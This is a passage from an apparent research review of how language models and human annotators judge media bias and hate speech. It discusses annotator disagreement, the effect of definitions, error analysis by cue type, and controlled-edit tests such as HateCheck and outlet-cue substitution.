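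Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a model is likely to be less robust for groups whose reasons it matches poorly. They did not test this, and the gaps between groups were small given that only one person from each group annotated each item. Young Black annotators' highlights also differed from those of the other groups, so a model that had learned the most common pattern would match them worst anyway. The results are more uncertain still because the two attribution methods often identify different words as important.

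The study shows why equal accuracy for two groups is not evidence that a model shares both groups' reasons equally. However, its models are old, and it examined sentiment rather than bias.

### Keeping the disagreement instead of voting it away

Most hate speech models learn from the majority label, and any that use highlights learn from the words most annotators marked. Muscato and colleagues compared this with training on the share of annotators who chose each label or marked each word. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the model learns the label as two thirds hateful and one third offensive. It also learns to weight each word by how many annotators marked it.

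One HateXplain post attacks people who support "illegal immigration". Two annotators labelled it hateful. The third labelled it offensive and was the only one to highlight "idiot". Majority voting removes both the offensive label and the word that probably best explains it. A model trained on the majority vote classified the post as hateful and did not highlight "idiot". A model trained on the annotators' vote shares highlighted the word, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although only one of the three annotators had chosen that label.

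The table compares two versions of one of their methods, which trains a model's attention to follow the words that people highlighted. The distance is 0 when the model's probabilities match the annotators' shares exactly.

| | HateXplain: votes | HateXplain: shares | HateBRXplain: votes | HateBRXplain: shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority label | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Distance from annotators' label shares | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
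| Overlap with highlighted words (F1) | 0.651 | 0.681 | 0.745 | 0.655 |

Training on the share of annotators who chose each label brought the models closer to the spread of human labels, with almost no loss of accuracy. The overlap between the words the models relied on and the words people highlighted rose slightly in HateXplain but fell in HateBRXplain, where annotators disagree less. With a different loss function, the HateXplain overlap dropped to 0.474. Muscato and colleagues conclude that keeping the variation generally improves both labels and explanations, but their figures support this more strongly for labels. They also used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

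Five people then rated highlights from a model trained on shares. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, their plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 5. How plausible an explanation is therefore depends on who rates it.

### How definitions and model suggestions change the labels

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have different ideas of what they are looking for. In Wessel and colleagues' experiment, changing the definition of "linguistic bias" moved the average rating by up to 0.8 points on a six-point scale. Lengthening a definition with more explanation and examples moved ratings for linguistic bias by only about a quarter of a point, and had no clear effect on ratings for gender, political or context bias. For most kinds of bias, changing the definition had the most effect on articles with middling ratings.

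But sharing a definition did not make people agree much. Among people who rated the same article under the same definition, alpha was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Across all four kinds of bias, two such people differed by 1.36 points on average, more than any change of definition moved the mean rating. BABE's alpha of 0.40 is well above the 0.17 for linguistic bias, the kind closest to what BABE covers. Its annotators' training may have helped, but labelling a sentence biased or non-biased is also simpler than rating a whole article.

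Language models already have their own definition of a concept before they are given a dataset's definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets that define toxicity differently. For example, "You are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. The models did better when their own explanation of the concept was close to the dataset's definition. When a model got a text wrong without detailed instructions, a better prompt corrected the error only 34.8% of the time.

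This is compatible with Wessel and colleagues' finding that models respond to definitions more strongly than people do. Casanova and colleagues' models also labelled fewer texts toxic under a narrower definition and more under a broader one. A definition can change how many texts a model flags without correcting its mistakes about particular texts. The models were also just as confident when the definition was wrong for the task, so their confidence did not reveal the mismatch.

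Models can also change people's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main dataset, 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination, some people saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others worked unaided. A majority vote of five annotators included 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked unaided and 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the interface displayed them.

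GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels instead of the unaided ones. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them, so the suggestions would also have changed what an analyst concluded about people's motives. Some suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that people had missed, since there were 20 to choose from. But annotators with suggestions did no better on the questions that checked basic understanding, although they said they understood the task better.

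Anyone using human labels to test a model should collect them without that model's help. Annotators who see the model's suggestions may adopt its concept of bias, and the model's agreement with them would then partly reflect its influence on them. If they all see the same suggestions, they will also agree with one another more, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

### Are human reasons the right target?

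If people have no single set of reasons, a claim that a model judges "for human reasons" has to refer either to how often people rely on each cue or to the reasons of a named group. A majority rationale isn't a substitute, because it may not match any one person's reasons. Suppose three annotators call the Harbour Ledger sentence biased. One marks "finally admitted" and "jumped the queue", another marks "finally admitted" and "migrants", and the third marks "jumped the queue" and "migrants". Two of the three annotators marked each phrase, so the majority rationale contains all three phrases, although no annotator marked them all.

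Some of the variation in people's reasons is surely noise, and if all of it were, averaging would recover one shared set of reasons. Wessel and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate inconsistency from real differences, because nobody rated the same article twice. But noise doesn't easily explain why one annotator keeps relying on world knowledge where another doesn't, or why people are so confident on items that divide them. It therefore seems right to name a distribution or a group when the text is contested. Doing so matters less for a post containing a slur that everyone highlights.

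Both options have practical problems. Three annotators per post give only a crude distribution, and members of a demographic group can differ widely among themselves. Researchers could also choose a group defined by its training, such as annotators trained to apply BABE's guidelines, which settle some of the group's reasons in advance. Whichever group they choose, they should compare how much the model's reasons overlap with people's to how much people's reasons overlap with one another's on the same texts, whether the reasons are highlighted words or moral considerations. A model that marks five words and shares two or three of them with a typical HateXplain annotator is doing about as well as another annotator would.

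Another argument is that a model should not copy some human reasons even when many people share them. The best-known example involves African American English. The 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to label it offensive.

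A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Annotators' race made no difference to how they rated posts in the dialect. The study suggests that people who don't speak the dialect may mistake some of its ordinary expressions, including reclaimed slurs, for obscenities.

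A model that gave the dialect the same weight as these annotators did would score well on reasoning alignment, but that weighting would make it a worse model. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that the dialect often signals cultural identity, and that treating it as toxic suppresses Black authors' speech more often than other people's.

Even if toxicity is defined as whatever people find offensive, not everything that sways their judgement need belong to the concept. Many of the annotators who labelled these tweets offensive would apparently have decided otherwise had they known the dialect, so the cue misled them by their own standards. This suggests aiming for the reasons people would still accept once they knew the relevant facts. That helps with misunderstandings but not with prejudice, since an annotator who looks down on Black speakers may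 still call a tweet offensive after learning the dialect. For those cases, researchers need a definition of toxicity that excludes dialect, and they have to justify it by argument rather than by how many people agree with it.

A model that uses dialect as a cue may not have learned to do so from prejudiced labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even with perfect labels, a model may learn and amplify a chance association between dialect and abuse in its training data. Correcting the labels would therefore not be enough to stop the model from relying on dialect.

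People's reasons are also hard to find out. Highlights and explanations are self-reports, and people can be wrong about what influenced them. In Jiang and colleagues' data, people's written explanations mentioned only 57% of the words they had highlighted themselves. Careless highlighting may explain some of the gap, but at least one of the two reports was often imprecise or incomplete.

An annotator who reacted to a tweet's dialect might sincerely have highlighted a swear word as the reason. Sap and colleagues found that dialect influenced labels by changing what annotators knew and checking whether their labels changed, a method that doesn't depend on self-reports. Psychologists similarly compare the weight people say they give each cue with the weight estimated from their judgements.

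## Sorting a model's errors by type of cue

A model's mistakes can suggest which cues it relies on. If a model keeps calling neutral news reports biased when they quote an angry politician, it is probably treating the politician's words as the outlet's own. Researchers need only the texts, the human labels and the model's labels to look for such patterns, so the method works even for commercial models they can't inspect. But anyone who reads a list of errors will find some pattern, so the method needs safeguards.

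### How the procedure works

The researchers decide which types of cue to look for before they see any of the model's errors. For news bias, these might be loaded wording in the outlet's own voice, loaded wording inside a quotation, identity terms and slanted background detail. If they chose the types afterwards, they could easily pick ones that happened to fit the errors. Even with a fixed list, about one type in twenty will look unusual by chance at the 5% significance level.

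People then code each text for the cues it contains, without seeing the model's label. A coder who knows that the model called a sentence biased may look harder for something that could have misled it. The coders also need to code texts that the model got right, because finding a quotation in 40% of the model's errors means little without knowing what share of the other texts contain one.

The next step is to separate false positives, which the model flagged and people did not, from false negatives, which people flagged and the model missed. One type can be much more common than the other. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model matched human hate speech labels on 86.4% of texts, but flagged 748 texts that people had called non-hateful and missed 270 that people had called hateful. The models in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts,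 made more errors of the opposite type, missing an average of 37 of the 46 posts that people had labelled hateful.

For each cue type, the false positive rate is the share of texts the model flagged among those that people did not flag. The false negative rate is the share the model missed among those that people flagged. Both rates need confidence intervals because some cue types will be rare. A 40% error rate has a 95% interval of about 31% to 50% when measured on 100 texts, and about 17% to 69% when measured on ten.

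Finally, the researchers compare these rates with how often individual annotators disagree with the majority of the other annotators on the same types of text. Without this comparison, a cue that everyone finds difficult could seem difficult only for the model.

Suppose two models and a typical annotator label 600 sentences, and each matches the majority label on 510. To keep the example simple, no sentence contains more than one type of cue.

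| Cue in the sentence | Majority label | Sentences | Model A errors | Model B errors | Annotator errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording, outlet's own voice | Biased | 200 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Slanted background detail | Biased | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Loaded wording in a quotation | Unbiased | 100 | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| Identity term, neutral wording | Unbiased | 100 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| None of these | Unbiased | 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
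| Total | | 600 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Both models have 85% accuracy, with 50 false positives and 40 false negatives each, so they also have the same F1 and kappa. Model A makes most of its false positives on quotations, where the annotator is often wrong too, so it may only be making a human mistake more often. Model B makes most of its false positives on neutral sentences that mention a group, where the annotator is wrong only 5% of the time. This is much better evidence that the model relies on a cue that people don't. Both models miss background detail, but the annotator misses just as much of it, so this isn't evidence that either model differs from people.

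### Attributes of hate speech

In some datasets, people have rated each text on several attributes as well as labelling it. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten items: sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide and hate speech overall. These attributes are judgements, so they are less concrete than cues such as a quotation or an identity term. But researchers can use them to find where a model and people start to diverge before reaching a label.

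*Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* (Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2026) compared human ratings of ten such attributes with ratings from small and large versions of two language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. All the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's on the more explicit attributes (insult, humiliation, and attack or defence). On respect, sentiment and overall hate speech, all the models tended to give higher ratings where people gave lower ones.

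Taken at face value, this means that a model could recognise an insult and still rate the comment as respectful. But the way the corpus codes its items may explain the result, at least for respect and sentiment. A higher number always means a more hateful comment, so a high number on the respect item means less respect. If a model gave high numbers to respectful comments, its ratings would look reversed even though it agreed with people about the comments.

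Later evidence suggests that the inversion is not a general feature of language models. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the survey's items word for word to nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They built a single hatefulness scale from the models' ratings and compared it with the scale from people's ratings. Respect, attack and insult had similar spacing on both scales, and the comments fell in much the same order (rank correlation 0.916).

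Jradi and colleagues also used a regression to combine a model's attribute ratings into one hate speech score. At best, the combined score accounted for 71% of the variation in the human-derived scores, which was better than asking the model directly for a judgement. But a regression can correct for an inverted attribute by giving it a negative weight. So the ratings contain much of the information in the human scores, but the model may not use the attributes as people do.

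A model that flags everything readily will have many false positives on every type of cue. Sachdeva and Boudol separated this general tendency from item-specific differences with a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing:

log(p<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub> − μ

The left side is the log odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next milder answer. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how hateful a comment has to be before raters endorse the item, α is the rater's overall reluctance to flag, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the threshold between the two answers. The last term, μ, is any extra reluctance this rater shows on this item. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at the values from human ratings and then estimated μ for each language model, using 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each.

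All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. After adjusting for that, they were all still more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest, based on the largest disagreements, that the models read the severe items literally and apply the overall label broadly. A model could then agree with people that a comment is hate speech but disagree about what makes it so.

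The same method can test for differences by target group. On 5,990 comments, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scores predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the survey questions, the four least capable models became significantly less likely to flag comments.

### Topics in TikTok comments

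In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments by answering whether each one refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were yes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the same questions and agreed with the human labels on 82.6% of comments.

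The researchers then used an algorithm to group similar comments into 22 topics. Agreement varied widely between them.

| Topic | Comments | Flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-5.2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the AfD, a far-right party | 438 | 5% | 6% | 96% |
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 34% | 75% |
| Criminal violence | 66 | 44% | 48% | 65% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 82% | 51% |
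| Islam | 38 | 66% | 63% | 50% |

The percentages for border control imply that all 25 disagreements were false positives. GPT-5.2 flagged 25 of the 34 border comments that people had not flagged (74%), compared with about 15% across all topics. The 95% interval for the border comments is 57% to 85%, so the difference is clear despite the small sample. The other model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, flagged 88% of the border comments.

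Hakimi and colleagues think the models respond to border vocabulary that often occurs with a negative tone, whatever the writer's stance. This would be a shortcut. But the guidelines given to both annotators and models list demands for stricter borders as a form of negative portrayal. The models may have applied that line more literally than the annotators did, which would be a difference in construct. The error counts fit both explanations.

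People and GPT-5.2 flagged similar shares of the comments about Islam, 66% and 63%, but agreed on only 50% of them. That is slightly below the 54% agreement expected if both had flagged comments at random at those rates.

When an earlier prompt asked GPT-5.2 only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, the model made ten false positives and two false negatives on this topic. With two questions, it made nine false positives and ten false negatives. The additional false negatives offset the false positives, which brought the flag rate close to the human one, but agreement fell from 68% to 50%. The first question may have caused these false negatives, since a comment attacking Muslims doesn't necessarily refer to immigrants.

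Splitting the question worked better on welfare. GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of the welfare comments with the single question and 34% with two, and its agreement with people rose from 60% to 75%. Hakimi and colleagues say the two questions stopped the model from labeling comments as anti-immigrant because they combined immigration words with a negative tone. That may be part of the reason, but the single-question prompt also used a different definition, which counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant. Some of the policy criticism that GPT-5.2 flagged therefore matched its instructions.

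With the single question, GPT-5.2 was about as strict on welfare comments as the strictest of the six annotators, so its departure from the majority was within the human range. That annotator flagged 65% of the welfare comments they labelled, while the other five flagged between 18% and 33%. The same annotator was no stricter than the others on comments supporting the AfD.

Errors concentrated in one topic can also have little effect on overall scores. Hakimi and colleagues trained some small classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels and others on human labels. Both groups made about 2.1 false positives for every false negative. Comments about borders appeared among the false positives at 5.1 times their rate in the test set for the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and at 2.4 times for those trained on human labels. But only about 11 test comments were about borders, and leaving them out changed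 macro F1 by at most 0.004.

However, a comment on a single topic can contain several types of cue. A comment about borders may contain a word for a group, a policy term and an attack on a politician, and the study did not code these separately. It shows which topics the models made errors on, but mostly leaves open what in the comments caused those errors.

### Labels of political slant

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors by label rather than by type of cue. Three researchers labelled news headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict as unbiased, unclear, not applicable, or biased against Israel, Palestine, both or others. Cohen's kappa between the researchers was 0.65 to 0.68.

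Several models then labelled 2,961 of these texts without training on the human labels. The best of the non-generative models was RoBERTa-MNLI, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. Given definitions of the labels, it reached an accuracy of 0.419 and a kappa of 0.133. People had called 41% of the texts unbiased, so a model that always answered "unbiased" would have been about as accurate. GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.553 and a kappa of 0.338 without the definitions. A model of RoBERTa's type that was trained on the human labels scored 0.772 on separate test texts, so this type of model can agree with people more closely than RoBERTa-MNLI did.

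Agreement was highest for "unbiased" and "biased against Palestine", and lowest for "biased against both" and "unclear". RoBERTa-MNLI missed the bias in more than half of the texts labelled as biased against Palestine and 42% of those labelled as biased against Israel. It also classified about a third of the unbiased texts as biased. Some of the variation in agreement may have little to do with cues, because the two labels with the highest agreement were also the two most common.

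Banik and colleagues also read through the trained RoBERTa model's errors. It labelled "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, and it treated a headline reporting a statement by Netanyahu as the outlet's own view. They conclude that models rely on emotive words and on which side a text mentions negatively, whereas people consider attribution, emphasis and context.

These examples are useful as hypotheses, but Banik and colleagues did not code the texts for cues or report error rates for each cue. The contrast may also be less sharp than it appears, because their guidelines told annotators that calling Palestinians terrorists was a sign of bias against Palestine, and that words such as "Zionist" and "occupation" could be signs of bias against Israel. A model trained on these labels could have learned the cue "terrorist" from the annotators and then applied it too widely.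 To test this, researchers could code every text containing the word for who uses it and about whom, then compare the error rates of the model and of individual annotators.

### Correct labels also need coding

The main limit of error analysis is that it misses labels that are right for the wrong reason. Model S, which answered "biased" whenever the Harbour Ledger's name appeared, would have made no errors if the test set had contained no conflict items.

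Researchers should therefore also code a sample of correct items and check whether it includes any conflict items. A random sample of 100 sentences that model H got right would include about ten, because H judges by the wording, while 100 that S got right would include none. If the whole dataset has no conflict items, coding more of it won't help.

Coders can also check any reasons that a model gives with its correct answers. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, describes an audit of 1,533 items with model-written reasons. Close to a fifth of the reasons were wrong, but only seven of the accompanying reference answers were. The task was not bias labelling, and a written reason may not reflect what produced an answer. But the audit shows that checking only the answers can miss many wrong reasons.

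Some apparent errors are disputes about the human label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes annotators' mistakes from disagreements that arise because a text is ambiguous or people see it differently. In the TikTok study, 3,800 of the 5,000 comments had only one annotator, so a model's "error" on one of these may be a disagreement with a single person. Border control was also among the topics annotators disagreed on most. On the 13 border comments that several people labelled, pairs of annotators agreed only 61% of the time.

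Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent expert to label 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 96% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous and 72% of those where it was split, so it makes sense to report a model's error rates separately for the two groups. The expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 comments, 26 of which only the model had flagged. The model's excess flags are therefore unlikely to be just a product of careless crowdworkers.

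Cues also tend to occur together. If most sentences with an identity term also contain a quotation, a high error rate on identity terms might be due to the quotations. Researchers can compare sentences that contain only one of the two, but the groups shrink quickly as more cues are considered. Five cues, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, so 600 sentences would average fewer than 19 per combination. Purpose-written test suites such as HateCheck can supply more examples of rare combinations.

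Word attributions on the false positives can suggest which of several cues mattered, though they may not reflect how the model chose its label. A more direct test is to remove the quotation, keep the identity term, and see whether the model's label changes.

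## Changing one cue at a time

A controlled edit changes one cue in a text and leaves the rest as it was. If the model's label changes too, the edit caused the change. Sorting errors by cue can't establish that a cue caused a label.

### Edits that should and shouldn't change the label

If the guidelines define bias as loaded wording, this sentence from earlier counts as biased: "The mayor finally admitted that migrants had jumped the queue for public housing, the Harbour Ledger reports."

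| Edit | Cue | Should the label change? |
|---|---|---|
| "finally admitted" to "said", and "jumped the queue for public housing" to "received public housing ahead of others" | Loaded wording | Yes |
| "migrants" to "landlords" | Identity term | No |
| "The mayor" to the name of a politician | Name | No |
| "the Harbour Ledger" to "the Valley Courier" | Outlet | No |

*Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024) takes its terms for these tests from CheckList, a method for testing language software. An invariance test uses an edit that should not change the output, and a directional test uses an edit that should move it in a known direction.

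Whether an edit is a directional test, where the label should change, or an invariance test, where it should stay the same, depends on the definition of bias. Changing "migrants" to "landlords" in a hateful post would be a directional test, because definitions of hate speech generally cover attacks on groups such as migrants but not on professions or landlords. Researchers need both kinds of test, since a model that labels every text biased would pass every invariance test.

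The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of texts whose label changes after the edit. It can reveal effects that don't appear in the totals. If a new outlet name changes ten of 100 labels from "unbiased" to "biased" and ten others from "biased" to "unbiased", the number of "biased" labels stays the same, but the flip rate is 20%.

Some labels will change after almost any edit because the text was close to the model's threshold. Researchers can estimate how many by also making an edit that is irrelevant to the judgement. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used this kind of control in *What Counts as Evidence?*, a study of how models choose between conflicting reports. The order of the reports shifted one model's choices by 41.8 percentage points, and adding irrelevant material to the prompt cut this to 16.0 points. Without the control, they could have credited most of that drop to the useful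 material they added.

### HateCheck

The HateCheck test suite (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains edits of both kinds. Its creators based the tests on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 use hateful statements and 11 use non-hateful statements that differ minimally from hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants.

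Five trained annotators labelled each case and agreed very closely (a kappa of 0.93), partly because Röttger and colleagues left out material such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. They also removed any case on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same template.

The first results showed why the hateful and non-hateful versions need to be tested together. Perspective, a commercial moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of statements like "I hate immigrants" but also flagged 46% of positive ones like "I love immigrants". On negated statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die", it was right only 3.8% of the time. A rival tool, SiftNinja, was right on 96.2% of the negated statements. But it caught only 7.9% of the "I hate" statements, so it probably just flagged very little.

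Röttger and colleagues also compared how accurately models classified cases about different groups, using templates that differed only in the group named. A BERT model they had trained on tweets was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and on 69% to 74% of the same cases about each of the other groups. Perspective was right on about 80% of the cases for every group.

### The same sentence about seven groups

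Wang and Song looked for this gap in four current language models from Chinese developers, which they ran in September 2026. HateCheck has 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each group, Wang and Song calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error on this group − mean error on the other six groups)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0. If a model misses a hateful statement about women and catches the same statement about the other six groups, that template adds 1 − 0 = 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses three of the other six, the template adds 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If it misses all seven, the template adds nothing, because the statement was equally hard whoever it named. Wang and Song calculated the measure separately for hateful templates, where errors are misses, and for non-hateful ones,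 where errors are false positives.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed labels | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

A model that missed 27 of the 325 statements about women, and no others, would have an excess of 8.3 points. Hy4 also missed statements about immigrants more often than those about other groups, by 2.9 points. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and no clear gap.

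Wang and Song call the weakness structural because it has persisted from BERT to much newer models. The claim seems too strong, because neither MiniMax nor Perspective shows the weakness.

Each model also gave a brief reason for its label. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful, and the reason it gave was that the sentence expressed aversion to a group. It labelled the same sentence about women non-hateful, describing it as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". On 30 templates, Hy4 labelled the statement about women non-hateful but labelled the same statement about other groups hateful. In 22 of these, its reason for the label on women described the hostility as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while its reason for at least one other group cited protected status. DeepSeek showed this contrast on nine of 16 templates and GLM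 on four of six.

Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different construct to women. The misses are good evidence that the identity term affects the label, but the models' stated reasons are weaker evidence of why it does. Once a model has answered "non-hateful", denying that the statement targets a group is an obvious justification, whichever group the statement names. Hy4's misses about immigrants show the same contrast on nine of 15 templates. The coding may also exaggerate the difference for women, because Wang and Song's automatic search patterns count "toward a woman" as a sign of personal hostility but include no equivalent for the other groups.

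The models' other errors also fit poorly with a rule that personal hostility isn't hate speech. All four models wrongly flagged the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." If Hy4 followed that rule, it should have left many of these unflagged.

A vague prompt might explain the gap, so Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech added, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women went from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 in GLM. The definition didn't close the gap, but it may have narrowed it. The intervals for Hy4 and DeepSeek are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about four points.

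The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants. It lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model now missed 13 statements it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition doesn't mention immigrants. HateCheck counts immigrants under national origin, so Hy4 applied the definition more narrowly than HateCheck does.

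GLM's false positives show why a controlled comparison is needed. Across all of HateCheck's non-hateful statements, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, for only some groups, and these accounted for eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people. On the shared templates, which contain no reclaimed slurs, the excess fell to 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. The slurs can't explain this remaining excess, but with only 96 non-hateful templates, it amounts to a few errors.

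### Signs of the outlet in political news

Political bias models often learn from articles labelled by outlet rather than individually. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, used a common dataset of this kind, with 27,327 articles after filtering. Each article's label (left, centre or right) is its outlet's rating on AllSides, a site that rates news outlets, so a model can predict the label just by recognising the outlet.

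To find the cues that reveal an article's outlet, Chun and colleagues trained a network to identify the outlet, which it did with 84% accuracy. They calculated how much each sentence contributed to the network's answer, deleted the one that contributed most, and repeated this until the network gave the true outlet a probability below 10%. They then sorted the deleted sentences by similarity into an average of 17.6 groups per outlet.

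Many of the cues have nothing to do with politics. Some Politico articles contain the line "You can unsubscribe at any time." Most USA Today articles begin with a place name such as "WASHINGTON", Fox News often uses double dashes, and the New York Times and the Washington Times write "Mr." before names. Researchers could easily delete the subscription notices, but not every trace of an outlet's style.

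Chun and colleagues trained six models to predict political bias, with accuracies of 78% to 87%. They then replaced each model's final layer and trained only the new layer to name the outlet. The new versions were right 54% to 78% of the time, which shows that the models' internal representations contain information about the outlet. Chun and colleagues infer that the models use this information to predict bias, but the new layer could be using information that the original layer did not use.

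Their next experiment directly tests whether the models use these cues. They put sentences typical of nine outlets, one at a time, at the start of 500 articles and checked whether a cue from an outlet with a different leaning changed the prediction. The average flip rate was 62% for BERT, 57% for its relative RoBERTa, 53% for one of the other models and about 37% for the remaining three.

For these averages, Chun and colleagues used only the most effective half of the fixed sentences and formulas, such as subscription notices, and the most effective 5% of the sentences with stylistic cues. A typical sentence would have changed fewer predictions. The effect also varied widely between outlets. The fixed sentences from Politico flipped 72% of BERT's predictions, while those from The Hill flipped 18%.

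The experiment also lacked a control sentence unconnected to any outlet, so we don't know how many predictions any odd opening would have changed. A sentence chosen for its dashes or its "Mr." also contains news, which might itself suggest a political leaning. The results for fixed sentences are more convincing, since a subscription notice has no political content.

Chun and colleagues then built a model that selects sentences useful for predicting bias but not for predicting the outlet. Fixed sentences flipped 2% to 6% of its predictions, and stylistic sentences flipped 11% to 18%. With an older method, which trains a model to predict bias while making the outlet hard to recover, some flip rates were still around 80% or 90%.

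The new model's accuracy was 67.6%, down from about 80% for the original six models. Part of that loss is welcome, because the test labels also come from outlets, so a model can score higher by recognising the outlet. But Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the new model may also discard real signs of slant that are typical of one outlet.

### Loaded words, names and quotations

People read and labeled each sentence in BABE, so the labels aren't determined by the outlet alone. Wessel and Horych tested a RoBERTa model trained on this data. The model belongs to an older generation of classifiers, but the study shows how to test for several cues and how hard the results can be to interpret.

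Wessel and Horych first scored individual words with LIME, a method that randomly deletes or swaps words and tracks how the model's output changes. The highest-scoring words included "bizarrely" and "heartlessness", which occur only once in the data. They take this as a sign that the model understands bias only superficially. But BABE's annotators were also looking for loaded words, so the model's reliance on them could equally be a way in which it agrees with people. Averages based on a single occurrence also vary more than averages over many, so rare words would tend to rank high anyway.

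Names were a more worrying cue, since a name alone isn't loaded wording. The model labeled the words "Donald Trump" on their own as biased, with a confidence of 0.531, and "Hillary Clinton" as not biased, with 0.809. The first figure is barely above an even chance, and a bare name is unlike anything in the training data. Names mattered less in whole sentences. Removing them lowered macro F1 from 0.82 to 0.79, and some of that drop may have come from damaging the sentences.

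Wessel and Horych also swapped terms within templates such as "[Politician] is a complete disaster for our nation." F1 was 0.97 for conservative politicians and 0.89 for socialists, and 0.75 for female terms and 0.68 for male ones. The model's labels therefore depended to some extent on the name or group. But each category had only four templates, so one sentence close to the model's threshold could account for much of a gap.

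In their last test, Wessel and Horych put biased statements inside quotations. The model correctly flagged 82% of the 50 original statements. Adding an introduction such as "Critics argue" turned each statement into a quotation and changed the intended label to "unbiased", but the model still flagged 52% of them, an accuracy of 48%. Wessel and Horych conclude that the model fails to recognise the change of context, though the drop from 82% to 52% shows that it did respond to some extent.

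It's also unclear whether people would call all the quoted versions unbiased. "Some say 'men are naturally better at math than women'" attributes a stereotype to nobody in particular, which is a common way to spread a claim without taking responsibility for it. Wessel and Horych chose the labels themselves, and they acknowledge that sentences with quotations can be biased. We would need other people's labels to know how many of the 52% were mistakes.

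### Identifying a cue and using it

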